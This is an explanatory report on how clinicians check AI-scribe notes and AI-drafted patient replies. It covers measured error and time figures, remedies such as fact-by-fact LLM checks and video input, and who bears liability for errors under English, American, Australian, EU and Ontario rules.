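The harm from an uncaught error also falls mainly on the patient, while the reviewer spends the time checking. Suppose an uncaught error takes only 11 minutes of the reviewer's own time, perhaps for a phone call from the pharmacist and a correction. If she counted nothing else, her threshold for checking would be a 10% error rate, so she would not check drafts with a 5.3% error rate. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses this conflict with a similar model, in which a worker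 and an institution attach different losses to a failure. It shows that a worker can delegate too much and check too little without any automation bias, because that is the best choice for her. In the model, a tiny difference in skill at spotting errors can also determine whether a worker checks carefully or not at all, so AI improves the work of good checkers and can make that of others worse. Most clinicians care what happens to their patients, which narrows the gap between their losses and the institution's, but training them about automation bias would not remove it.

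Lijo assumes that each draft has at most one error that matters. At UC Davis, Taylor and colleagues recorded 23 serious ratings in 19 drafts, so some drafts had more than one serious problem. A reviewer who stops after correcting a wrong dose may miss an invented diagnosis. Lijo also assumes that every correction is right, but some physicians who oversaw Google's g-AMIE made its diagnoses worse.

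For clinical notes, the least realistic assumption is that the chance of finding an error stays constant, because rereading may never reveal an omission that the clinician has also forgotten. If a third of serious errors were of that kind, about 18 notes per 1,000 would still contain one however long she checked. Errors that are slow to find also change the result. With *k* at five minutes and the other values unchanged, the threshold rises to 4.2%, the best checking time is only 1.2 minutes, and she misses 42 of the 53 errors.

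Lijo reran the model with two other search patterns, one in which errors become easier to find over time and one in which they become harder. The formula for the best checking time no longer held. But in 11 of 12 comparisons, a reviewer who trusted the AI too much was faster and less accurate than one who knew the error rate, and in the other she was no slower and no more accurate. Lijo proves that excessive trust never leads to more checking or to fewer errors getting past review, whatever the search pattern, so this conclusion is much more reliable than any specific checking time.

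### Measured times for replies to patients

Researchers have timed how clinicians use AI-drafted replies to patients more closely than how they check notes. For *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), Soumik Mandal and colleagues at New York University studied 75 health professionals and more than 55,000 messages between October 2023 and August 2024. The professionals used 19.4% of the drafts, and the share rose from 12% to 20% as the team improved the instructions to the software.

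The median response time was 331 seconds when professionals used a draft and 355 when they didn't, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. But the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that got no response. About four drafts went unused for each one used, so spending six seconds on each unused draft would cancel the 24-second saving. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes the researchers' estimate that reading a draft and the patient's message takes 135% longer than reading the message alone. The researchers couldn't tell how often professionals read the drafts they didn't use. Professionals also chose when to use a draft, perhaps for the easier messages, so the software may not have caused the whole 24-second difference.

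*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) analysed 919 replies by 100 physicians at a hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands, and shows how the time was spent. The table gives median times, so the first two columns don't add up to the third.

| How the physician replied | Before starting the reply | Writing or editing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
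| Started from a blank page | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Used the draft and kept at least 10% of it | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds |
| Started from the draft but kept less than 10% | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds |

Physicians who kept much of the draft wrote faster but spent longer reading first, so their total time barely changed. Their replies were also longer, at 54 words instead of 34. Those who discarded most of the draft had the longest median time, although Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues describe the totals as similar across groups. An earlier pilot, *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, found no change in reading, writing or total reply time, but its users reported less emotional exhaustion, so drafts may make replies less tiring to write even if they don't save time.

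*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a Dartmouth study, makes the stronger claim that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply. The researchers collected 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians, used 144,000 as training data, and evaluated drafts on three sets of 100 to 300 messages. A language model compared each draft with a clinician's reply and estimated how much text the clinician would have to add and delete. On the 100 partly synthetic messages, the best models reduced the expected editing by only 25% to 26%. About 80% of the text drafted by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched nothing in the clinician's reply, and its drafts lacked 57% of what the clinician had written.

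These figures measure differences in text, not time, and they probably overstate how much editing a clinician would do. When Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the expected editing fell by only 24%. But a busy clinician might send a colleague's reply almost unchanged, because it can be good without matching what they would have written.

Some of the differences do affect care. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special adaptation did so in 2%. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a drug for acid reflux. The draft suggested changing her diet, but the physician asked whether she might be pregnant. Improving a draft like that requires rethinking the case, which takes longer than correcting a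 word.

Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says that colleagues save about 25% of their time on short messages, but that editing three quarters of a draft may take longer than writing from scratch. He guesses that drafts bring a substantial benefit only when clinicians edit less than 30% of the text. At UC Davis, the median edit to a scribe's note was 9.0% of the words, so notes would meet his threshold far more easily than messages. The Dartmouth team has not yet measured how long editing takes.

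The New York and Groningen teams measured time using the record system's logs, so their results cover only the first of Lijo's two measures.

### How many clean drafts justify lighter checking

A reviewer can safely check less only if she knows the scribe's error rate, and an organisation can learn that rate only by auditing drafts. If an auditor examines *n* randomly chosen drafts and finds no serious error, the true rate of serious errors is below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence (the "rule of three"). The next table applies the exact version of this rule to the worked example.

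| Error rate the audit must rule out | Clean drafts needed in a row | Best checking time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.65% or more | 112 | 1.16 minutes |
| 1.33% or more | 225 | 0.46 minutes |
| 0.83% or more (the threshold) | 358 | None |

Physicians at UC Davis assessed 356 drafts, nearly the 358 required in the last row, but found serious errors in 19. A single error among the 358 would raise the requirement to about 570 drafts. Even a scribe with half the threshold error rate would have only a 22% chance of producing 358 clean drafts, so an organisation should plan for a larger audit that allows for a few errors. If a missed error uses up 20 hours instead of two, the requirement rises to about 3,600 clean drafts.

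These numbers assume that the auditor finds every serious error, but even the people who checked Zhou's notes against an accurate transcript missed some errors. The result also applies only to the kind of visit in the sample. Clean notes from routine check-ups are little evidence of how the scribe will perform in a noisy consultation through an interpreter. The result no longer applies once the vendor changes the software, which is one reason Taylor and colleagues recommend monitoring for as long as the scribe is in use.

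An organisation could also reserve the most careful checking for the riskiest drafts, but reviewers would need a way to recognise them. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI tools for regulated firms, found that reviewers had to check all the output of a tool that gave no indication of its confidence. Requiring the tool to cite its sources and indicate its confidence cut the share they had to check to 49%, and errors stayed within the permitted limit in 17 of 20 configurations.

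Sometimes an audit shows that checking is a waste of time. In Lijo's experiment, a cheaper model drafted 140 financial briefs with no natural errors, which puts its error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence. At the prices in the instructions, checking was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%. The AI reviewer had no information about the drafting model's record. It checked every line of the 20 drafts it received and corrected nothing. Drafting and review together took 3.2 times as long as having a stronger model write the briefs alone.

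## What helps reviewers catch more errors?

The most valuable remedies make errors quicker to find, so the reviewer saves time and misses fewer of them. A reminder to be careful can only make the reviewer check for longer. In the worked example of Lijo's model, halving the average time to find an error from a minute to 30 seconds would cut the best checking time from 1.85 minutes to 1.27. It would also cut the number of notes that still contain a serious error from about eight per 1,000 to about four.

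The evidence behind the proposed remedies varies a good deal:

| Basis | Remedies |
|---|---|
| Experiments | Prompts that make people stop and judge; automated fact-by-fact checks; adding video to the recording |
| Use in health systems | A pilot in which physicians rate drafts; comparing samples of notes with transcripts |
| Recommendations, or inference from known errors | Short checklists; recalling the visit before reading; links to the recording; stating findings aloud; access to the patient record; planted errors in routine work; alerts about editing; a route for patients' corrections |

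None of the experiments followed clinicians as they signed notes about real patients, so even the remedies in the top row may work differently in a clinic.

### Deciding what to look for before reading

A short list can direct the clinician to where scribes most often make consequential errors. Based on the census of three scribes, the list would cover allergies, each drug and its dose, the patient's identity, examination findings recorded after a telephone call, and anything the doctor said and then withdrew. Fox and colleagues present the census partly as a guide to where a signing clinician's attention matters most. Three of its groups (allergies and medication lists, invented identities, and history recorded as examination) contain about 109 of its 265 distinct errors, or 41%. Adding diagnoses the doctor stated but the scribe left out brings the share to 53%.

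Each item on the list should be a question with a definite answer. "Does the note give the patient's allergy status?" can expose an omission, while "Does the note look right?" gives the clinician no reason to think of allergies. The list also has to stay short. Six items at five seconds each would add half a minute per note, or ten minutes over 20 patients, which is a large part of the 14 to 22 minutes a day that scribes saved in the studies of working time. A hospital could drop the question about identity, for example, if its scribe takes the patient's name and sex from the record. A list may also draw attention away from everything that isn't on it.

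Before opening the draft, the clinician can also write down the visit's main facts from memory, such as the diagnosis, any drug she started or stopped, the dose, and the next steps. In the invented consultation about blood pressure, a doctor who has just written "amlodipine 5" should more easily spot the incorrect "10 mg" in the draft than one who reads the draft first. These notes also give her an independent record to check the draft against.

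Recalling the visit probably takes 10 or 20 seconds and works best straight afterward. It won't recover details the reviewer has already forgotten. The likely causes of missed errors, especially automation bias and fading memory, make a benefit plausible but don't show how large it is.

### Links from the note to the recording

When the sentences of a draft link to the conversation, a clinician can catch a hallucination by following the link and finding nothing that supports the sentence. She can also catch a misattribution if she reads enough of the passage to see, for example, that the patient was talking about her sister. But the links don't help her find omissions, because an omitted fact has no sentence to link from.

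Reversing the links would help a little. The software could highlight every part of the transcript that the note doesn't use, including an omitted warning about swollen ankles. But it would also highlight greetings, repetitions and talk about parking, so the clinician would still have to pick out the facts that matter.

The design of a link affects which errors the reviewer can find. She needs a link to the audio to catch a misheard drug name, and a display that includes the next few sentences to catch a dose that was withdrawn. Following 30 links at five seconds each takes two and a half minutes, which is longer than the best total checking time in the worked example. Links are therefore more practical for doubtful sentences and checklist items than for the whole note.

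### Prompts that make people stop and judge

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think about a machine's output before they can continue. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested such steps on 214 people in Britain and the United States. Each person completed five AI-assisted writing tasks online, such as analysing product reviews or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, participants saw a plan of steps and a draft that followed it. The team had prepared both in advance, so everyone saw the same text. Three of the five plans contained an error, such as a missing step, and the error carried over into the draft.

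Participants first rated how ready the output was for use. They then went through one of four conditions, rated it again and wrote feedback.

| Condition | People | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 60 | Click "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | 45 | Choose a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed |
| What-if | 50 | Pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed |
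| Both | 59 | Answer the assumptions prompt, then the what-if prompt |

The researchers read the feedback to see who had found the errors, and counted accepting a faulty output as overreliance. Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions prompt and highest with the what-if prompt, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). But neither prompt differed significantly from having no prompt. The experiment gives some reason to prefer the assumptions prompt to the what-if prompt, and much less reason to think that either is better than a "Proceed" button.

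The accuracy results are harder to interpret because the raw and adjusted figures conflict. In the raw figures, the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback. After the researchers adjusted for individual differences and for the task, the assumptions prompt was associated with lower odds of accurate feedback than no prompt (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). Tasks with errors also had lower accuracy than the other tasks in the raw figures but higher accuracy after adjustment. The adjusted model may have coded right and wrong answers the opposite way round, in which case the assumptions prompt did better than no prompt. If the coding is correct, it did worse. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt was the most effective at reducing overreliance, but these results can't support that conclusion.

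The prompts did not measurably increase overall workload. People rated the two prompts together as the most helpful, but also as more demanding than the assumptions prompt alone, and the combination did not significantly improve their accuracy. So a hospital that chose a prompt by asking staff which they liked best could easily pick the wrong one.

Interviews with 12 other people showed that when a prompt appeared, participants often went back to source material they had barely looked at before. This effect may be more relevant to clinical notes, where a similar prompt might ask what the scribe has assumed, for instance that a treatment the doctor proposed went ahead. A clinician who sees the same question 20 times a day may soon answer it without thinking, and an experiment with five tasks can't show how quickly that happens.

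### Why a second language model misses omissions

An LLM judge can compare every draft with its transcript without using the clinician's time. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to the census, measured which errors such judges find. This required pairs of notes that were identical except for one known error.

Public collections of consultations include clinicians' notes, but the team couldn't use those notes as the correct versions because all 98 that it audited differed materially from their transcripts. They differed on an average of 10.7 points per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The team therefore used language models to list the facts in each transcript and repair the note until it matched the list. It then made 500 faulty copies, of which 298 lacked one fact and 202 had something added or altered.

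Removing a fact completely was hard. In the repaired notes, 32% of facts appeared in more than one place, and 44% of the attempts to remove every trace of a fact failed the team's checks. The benchmark therefore includes copies in which part or all of the removed fact still appears elsewhere in the note.

The main analysis tested eight judge designs on 495 of the pairs. The designs varied in whether the judge had to look for omissions, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. The measure was the share of pairs in which the judge scored the faulty note below the correct one, with ties counting as half, so random guessing would give 0.5.

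| Kind of error | Range across the eight judges |
|---|---|
| Added or altered content | 0.79 to 0.94 |
| Omission | 0.50 to 0.63 |

Even these figures overstate how well the judges would do in a hospital, which has only the draft and no correct copy to compare it with. When the judges saw one note at a time, the best of those that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the correct notes. One judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts flagged 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the correct ones.

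Fox and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the note contains text the judge can check. The judge can look for a wrong dose in the transcript, but when the note leaves out a drug, it has no text to look up. The team tried better instructions, repeated votes and software that rewrites the prompt automatically, but none made the judges usable for omissions. Allowing one judge to reason at length before answering raised its score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, which is still poor.

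People don't seem to share this difficulty with omissions. In Biro's experiment with replies to patients, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, although they caught only a quarter to a third of each.

### Checking the transcript's facts one by one

Detection improved when the team replaced the question "is anything missing?" with many small questions about particular facts. One method does this in a series of steps:

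1. A language model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the clinically important facts. There are about 39 per consultation.
2. An automated audit removes duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades the importance of the rest.
3. A model checks whether each remaining fact is in the note.
4. The system flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

In a test on a smaller set of notes, flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission, while setting a threshold on the percentage of listed facts that the note covers caught 7.6%. Both methods used the same answers from the model and had the same rate of false alarms. With about 38 facts on the list, one missing fact barely changes the percentage covered.

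The other method uses a single prompt that tells the model to list the facts in the transcript, check each one and score the note out of ten. Any score below ten counts as a flag. This prompt came out of the automatic rewriting and performed badly at first, but it became useful when the team gave the model enough room to carry out the instructions.

| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
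| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Correct notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation from the transcript | A score below ten |
| Approximate cost | 45 cents per note | 5 cents per run |

The figures for the single prompt use the majority verdict of three runs. The separate steps detect fewer omissions and cost more, but reviewers can act much faster on a flag that identifies the missing fact.

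One of the altered notes, for example, lacked the patient's allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic. A conventional judge read the whole note and missed the omission because the remaining text was accurate. With the separate steps, the model lists facts from the transcript alone, so the list includes the allergy. The audit grades it as critical, the next check finds no mention of it in the note, and the clinician receives a flag about a missing clindamycin allergy, which she can correct in seconds. The single prompt makes the same comparison inside one response. If it finds the allergy missing, the score might fall to nine, but the clinician would learn only that something is wrong and would have to compare the note with the transcript to find out what.

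Both methods rarely catch a missing fact when it still appears elsewhere in the note. In one case, the doctor had found an important sign on examination, and the correct note recorded it under both the examination and the conclusions. When the team removed both entries, the separate steps identified the missing sign. When it removed only the examination entry, no method flagged the note, although the examination now read as normal and the conclusions still relied on the sign. Across 57 notes of this kind, the separate steps flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. Readers may still find the fact if they go through the whole note, but they will be misled if they look only at the examination.

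### What the flags would do for a clinician

At UC Davis, physicians found omissions in 18% of drafts, or 180 per 1,000. If the benchmark's rates held there, the separate steps would flag about 66 drafts per 1,000, of which 44 would have an omission and 22 would be false alarms. They would miss the other 136 drafts with omissions.

Whether this helps depends on what the clinician does with the unflagged drafts. Suppose she normally catches a third of omissions, or 60 of the 180. If she corrects all the flagged omissions and checks the other drafts as carefully as before, she will catch about 89. If she assumes the unflagged drafts are safe and stops checking them, she will catch at most 44, fewer than without the software. With the single prompt, that maximum would be 66.

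The benchmark's rates don't carry over to real drafts. Fox and colleagues also ran both methods on 261 notes from the census, 87 with a verified omission and 174 in which the census had found nothing. The separate steps flagged 51.7% of the first group and 22.4% of the second, while the single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of the flags in the second group may be real omissions, because an error counted in the census only if it survived a strict review. With a new threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the first group and 5.2% of the second. A hospital would have to set its own threshold, using drafts of its own that people had already checked.

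Another reason for caution is that the researchers sell tools for evaluating AI systems and designed the separate steps themselves. The steps also resemble how they built the benchmark, which may have given the method an advantage. A physician reviewed ten notes on which the method and a conventional judge disagreed, without knowing which was which, and sided with the method every time, but that physician was one of the authors. The method is also weak at detecting hallucinations, since added content doesn't remove any fact from the list. A hospital that used it would also need a conventional judge to look for them.

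Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, go further and have a model repair the draft. Their system lists the medical concepts in the transcript, finds those missing from the draft and prompts the model to add a short sentence for each, based on the transcript. They tested it with four language models on 45 real rehabilitation sessions and 40 simulated consultations. In every condition, it increased how much of the clinician's own note the draft covered, by at most 5.59 percentage points on one measure and 7.08 on another.

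Those additions give the reviewer more text to check. They may also put back details that were sensibly left out. The therapists in the study wrote about one word for every 13 spoken in the session, so they clearly left out a great deal on purpose. Showing the clinician the list of missing concepts would let her choose which to include, though she would have another list to read.

### Giving the scribe more to work from

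When a draft contains fewer errors, the reviewer has fewer to miss. Clinicians can most easily improve the assistant's input by saying their findings aloud and stating any correction in full, as Kuhn advises. Speaking aloud also gives the patient a chance to object. But it lengthens the consultation slightly, and a doctor may not want to name a suspected cancer while still examining the lump.

Access to the patient's record would give the scribe names, dates and current drugs, which might have prevented some of the errors in the census. But records contain errors too. If the record still lists a drug that the patient stopped last year and the scribe copies it into today's note, the clinician has to ask her whether she still takes it, because comparing the note with the recording won't settle that.

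Video has the most direct experimental support, at least for medication histories. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026), ten Australian pharmacists used smart glasses to record simulated interviews with the medicine packets in view. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then filled in a structured medication history. The team tested it on 100 interviews, first with video and sound and then with sound alone, and checked 2,160 items of information.

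| | Video and sound | Sound alone |
|---|---|---|
| All items correct | 98% | 81% |
| Drug name correct | 98% | 80% |
| Strength and form correct | 97% | 28% |
| Omissions | 10 | 358 |
| Wrong content | 36 | 52 |

Most of the improvement came from details printed on the packet, which nobody needed to say aloud. Video made no significant difference to how well the reason for taking each drug was recorded. The fall in wrong content could be due to chance (p = 0.063).

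The conditions favoured video because every interview included the packets, the labels were new and the lighting was mostly good. The team also refined its instructions to the model using only video recordings, so audio alone might have done better with instructions written for it. Video would add much less to a consultation about low mood with no packets on the table.

Video also changes what the reviewer has to look for. Omissions made up 87% of the errors with sound alone, but 36 of the 46 errors that remained with video were wrong content, including a 145 mg tablet recorded as 160 mg and a prawn allergy recorded as no known allergies. These errors look plausible, but a reviewer who has the images can check them. The system supplied pictures of the labels and a word-for-word transcript for checking, and Menz and colleagues report that these were enough to resolve all ten omissions. They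 didn't test how many errors a busy pharmacist would catch using the pictures and transcript. Patients would also have to accept a camera in the consultation.

### Checks across the organisation

The remaining remedies are for the organisation, although who has to carry them out depends on rules that differ between countries.

A pilot with rated drafts is the usual first step, and UC Davis has shown that it is practical. Taylor and colleagues report that the rating form took a median of 38 seconds to fill in. They asked each physician to rate 20 drafts, which would take about 13 minutes, plus the time to read them properly. Despite regular reminders, the median physician rated only 11. The hospital learned from the ratings which errors to expect from its scribe, but the ratings weren't designed to measure whether the exercise made the physicians better reviewers.

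After the launch, auditors can look for errors that clinicians overlooked by comparing a random sample of signed notes with the recordings, much as the Wisconsin team compared AI-drafted notes with transcripts. Playing 100 recordings in full would take more than 22 hours at 13.4 minutes each, the average consultation length in Anderson's simulations. Software could select suspicious notes, but auditors should still check some chosen at random to find the kinds of error that the software misses. The organisation also has to keep the recordings until the audit is over.

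A more direct way to measure vigilance would be for the software to occasionally insert a known error into a draft and record whether the clinician corrected it. With one planted error in every 50 drafts, however, a physician who sees 20 patients a day would need 50 working days to encounter 20 planted errors. If she caught ten, her true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, so the method is better suited to measuring a whole department than to judging one physician. The system would also have to remove every planted error she missed before the note took effect. Clinicians should know in advance that the organisation plants errors, since they might otherwise lose trust in the scribe or in their employer.

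Alerts based on how much physicians edit drafts take much less work, because the scribe can collect the data automatically. At the UC Davis average, a physician with 20 patients would sign about three unedited drafts a day, so a lasting rise to ten would justify comparing a few of her notes with the recordings. Taylor and colleagues also recommend tracking the share of drafts that physicians edit heavily, because a rise might mean a software update had made the drafts worse. UC Davis was still studying how well the vendor's editing figures match the physicians' own ratings. If physicians know that unedited drafts trigger an alert, some may change a word in each draft to avoid it.

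Patients can catch errors that every other check has missed, as the Healthwatch stories show. To do this, they need to see the note soon after the visit and know whom to contact. Someone then has to compare the complaint with the recording, if it still exists, and correct every copy, including any letter already sent to another doctor. The complaint should also reach the people who audit the scribe. If the practice treats an invented allergy as a typo, corrects it for one patient and tells nobody else, the same fault can continue in other patients' notes.

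## Who is responsible for an error in a clinical note?

Health authorities and professional bodies in England, Australia, Canada and the United States hold the clinician who signs an AI-drafted note responsible for its accuracy. The clinician's employer may have to compensate a patient harmed by an error, and the vendor's share depends largely on its contract with the employer. No court appears to have published a judgment on liability for harm from an AI-drafted note, and NHS England calls liability for AI products in the health service "complex and largely uncharted".

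Being responsible for a note doesn't make a clinician liable for every error in it. In a negligence claim, a court generally asks whether the clinician took reasonable care. A doctor who read the draft properly and missed a subtle error may have a defence that a doctor who signed without reading does not. Older dictation software has already caused the kind of harm that leads to claims. Topaz and colleagues mention a report in which "normal vascular flow" became "no vascular flow", which led to an unnecessary procedure, and another that confused the location of a tumour, which led surgeons to operate on the wrong site.

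### The duties in England, from vendor to patient

England has unusually detailed guidance, and 27 different scribes are in use there, according to Stanciuc. The main duties are as follows:

| Who | What they must do, or may do |
|---|---|
| Vendor | Produce a clinical safety case for the product, add safeguards against misuse, and comply with medical device law if the product has a medical purpose |
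| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | Regulate the scribes that count as medical devices |
| NHS England | Keep a registry of suppliers that certify themselves |
| Hospital trust or GP practice | Assess the product, produce its own safety case, train staff, and monitor accuracy with data it collects itself |
| Clinician | Tell the patient about the scribe, check every draft and correct it before it enters the record |
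| Patient | May refuse the scribe, ask for copies of the recording and notes, and ask for corrections |

NHS England checks only that suppliers on the registry have completed the required paperwork, and it endorses none of them. It expects each trust or practice to decide for itself whether a product is safe enough, including whether the vendor has classified it correctly under medical device law.

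NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter written jointly with the MHRA, tells hospital boards to make sure that staff know the AI's drafts may be wrong, that incident reporting works, and that somebody considers automation bias as a risk. The boards' contracts should also let them audit the vendor and deal with changes when the vendor updates the AI model.

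The MHRA settled a long argument about device status on 29 July 2026. Under MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. The agency illustrates the rule with nine examples, including these:

- A scribe that summarises a consultation for the clinician to review is not a device.
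- A scribe that suggests clinical codes for conditions somebody named aloud is not a device.
- The same summarising scribe becomes a device if the manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes".
- A scribe with an optional "insights" feature that suggests diagnoses is a device, even if a disclaimer tells clinicians not to rely on it.
- A scribe that files its own notes and orders tests without a clinician's approval is a device.

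Two products that work identically can be subject to different legal duties because their advertisements differ. The rules also differ within the United Kingdom, where the guidance covers England, Scotland and Wales, while EU device law applies in Northern Ireland.

The main objection, made in the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, is that software which decides what is important enough to include in a summary is already making judgements that can influence care. The college also expects clinicians and trusts to bear more responsibility for errors once vendors are outside device law. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, other doctors and patient advocates object that the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they aren't trained to assess.

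The technology industry takes the opposite view. *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), a statement by the trade association techUK, describes most scribes as administrative tools and the earlier demand for device status as a cautious interim measure. It also notes that trusts can still choose to buy only products registered as devices.

In June 2025, NHS England's position was that any product that summarised consultations needed at least Class I device status, according to SSLMCs, a group of local committees that represent GPs. Class I is the lowest class, and certification by an outside body starts at the next one, Class IIa. Class I products never had to pass an independent test of accuracy, so the July decision didn't remove one. It did remove some of vendors' legal duties, such as the duty to look for problems after a device goes on sale. NHS England still requires suppliers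 to produce a safety case for any digital product, whether or not it is a device.

Formally, whether a scribe is a medical device depends on the product's purpose. But in all five of the MHRA's examples of scribes that are not devices, the clinician reviews the output. That review is much of the reason it seems safe to treat the draft as paperwork, although reviewers may miss half the errors or more. MHRA (2026) stressed in its announcement that clinicians must still verify the output before anyone uses it in patient care.

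### Who would pay in England

Suppose the invented patient from the first section takes 10 mg of amlodipine because her doctor signed draft A, then faints and breaks a hip. She would probably claim against the hospital trust or the GP practice. NHS England warns that these organisations may owe patients a *non-delegable duty of care*, which they can't pass to a supplier. If nobody else is clearly liable, or the supplier doesn't have enough insurance, the trust or practice may be liable. It could then try to recover the compensation from the supplier.

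Pulse's *GP liability warning as health secretary pushes use of AI in NHS* relayed this warning to general practice. It may matter most there because a small practice may have to accept the vendor's standard terms, whereas a large trust can negotiate over who pays for which errors. NHS England also advises organisations to settle what happens if they customise the product, for example by writing their own note templates. Otherwise, if a note omits an allergy, the vendor might blame the organisation's template for having no space to record it.

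The doctor's professional regulator could separately investigate whether her conduct was acceptable. It would judge her differently if she had signed 40 drafts in ten minutes than if she had read this one carefully and remembered saying "ten".

### The United States, Australia and the EU

Most American scribes have no specific oversight from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) because vendors sell them as administrative tools, as Topaz and colleagues explain. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software for administrative support from the definition of a medical device. A scribe that began to suggest diagnoses could lose that exemption, so the boundary is roughly the same as in Britain.

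American professional bodies fill some of the gap. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license doctors, advised in 2024 that a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its output. In guidance on AI issued in September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI asked hospitals to train staff, monitor quality and report safety events confidentially. Employers are best able to carry out these duties, but the guidance is voluntary.

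The Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (Ahpra) published *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare* in 2024. The guidance makes practitioners responsible for checking the accuracy of records that an AI scribe drafts, whether or not the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), Australia's medical device regulator, has approved the product. The TGA doesn't treat a scribe as a medical device if it only turns a conversation into a record, but does if it also proposes a diagnosis or treatment that the clinician hasn't mentioned.

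The European Union's AI Act contains the most explicit duties on human oversight, but they apply only to high-risk systems. Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) explains that a medical AI tool is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device must be assessed by an outside body. Opinion now seems to be moving towards treating a scribe as a device even if it only produces a first draft for a doctor, though some lawyers have assumed otherwise. The Swedish Medical Products Agency has been particularly influential in this shift.

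Under EU device law, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions generally belongs in Class IIa or above, which require outside assessment. A scribe that counts as a device for that reason would therefore usually meet both conditions for being high-risk. Its vendor would have to design it so that people can oversee it effectively and stay aware of automation bias, and the hospital would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

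These duties are not yet in force. The EU postponed them this year in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

| Place | Outside review of a scribe that only drafts notes | Duties on others besides the clinician |
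|---|---|---|
| England | None by the device regulator | Vendor and employer each produce a safety case, and the employer trains and monitors |
| United States | Usually none by the FDA | Voluntary guidance for hospitals on training, monitoring and reporting |
| Australia | None by the device regulator | Privacy and recording laws |
| EU | Required if the scribe is a device in Class IIa or above, which is disputed | From 2028, design duties on vendors and oversight duties on hospitals, if the scribe is high-risk |
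| Ontario, Canada | The province scored products for an approved list, which clinicians need not use | Approved vendors supply a security report every year |

### How Ontario chose 20 scribes

Ontario tested AI scribes before recommending them. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, published on 12 May 2026, reports that the results had little effect on the choice.

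Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, ran the process with advice from the health ministry and two health agencies, OntarioMD and Ontario Health. Vendors first declared that their products met certain requirements, and evaluators then scored the vendors that had done so. The agency approved 20 vendors, and the arrangement took effect in April 2025.

The second stage included a test of accuracy. Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and the vendors sent back the notes their software produced. Medical professionals then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete. The audit team reviewed the evaluators' comments, without running any tests of its own, and found at least one kind of inaccuracy for every one of the 20 approved products.

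| What the evaluators found | Approved products (of 20) |
|---|---|
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Invented information | 9 |
| Key details about mental health missing in at least one test | 17 |
| Mental health problems or key details about them missing in both tests | 6 |

The invented information included therapy referrals and blood test orders that nobody had mentioned in the recordings. Evaluators singled out the statement "no masses found", because nobody had discussed masses in the recording. A doctor who later read that might reasonably put off an examination the patient needed.

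These are counts of products, so they don't give an error rate per note. Each product had only two consultations, and the audit report has no comparable figures for notes by clinicians. The software has probably changed since the tests. But 12 of the 20 vendors submitted a note with the wrong drug even though the test conditions favored them. Vendors produced the notes on their own premises, with no live demonstration, and only signed a statement that they hadn't edited them. They could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result.

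The test then counted for very little. The table shows the maximum score for each criterion and the average score of the approved vendors.

| Criterion | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 |
| System security | 63 | 45 |
| Contract negotiation | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format | 47 | 43 |
| Business matters, including price and training | 28 | 23 |
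| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Independent security report | 20 | 7 |
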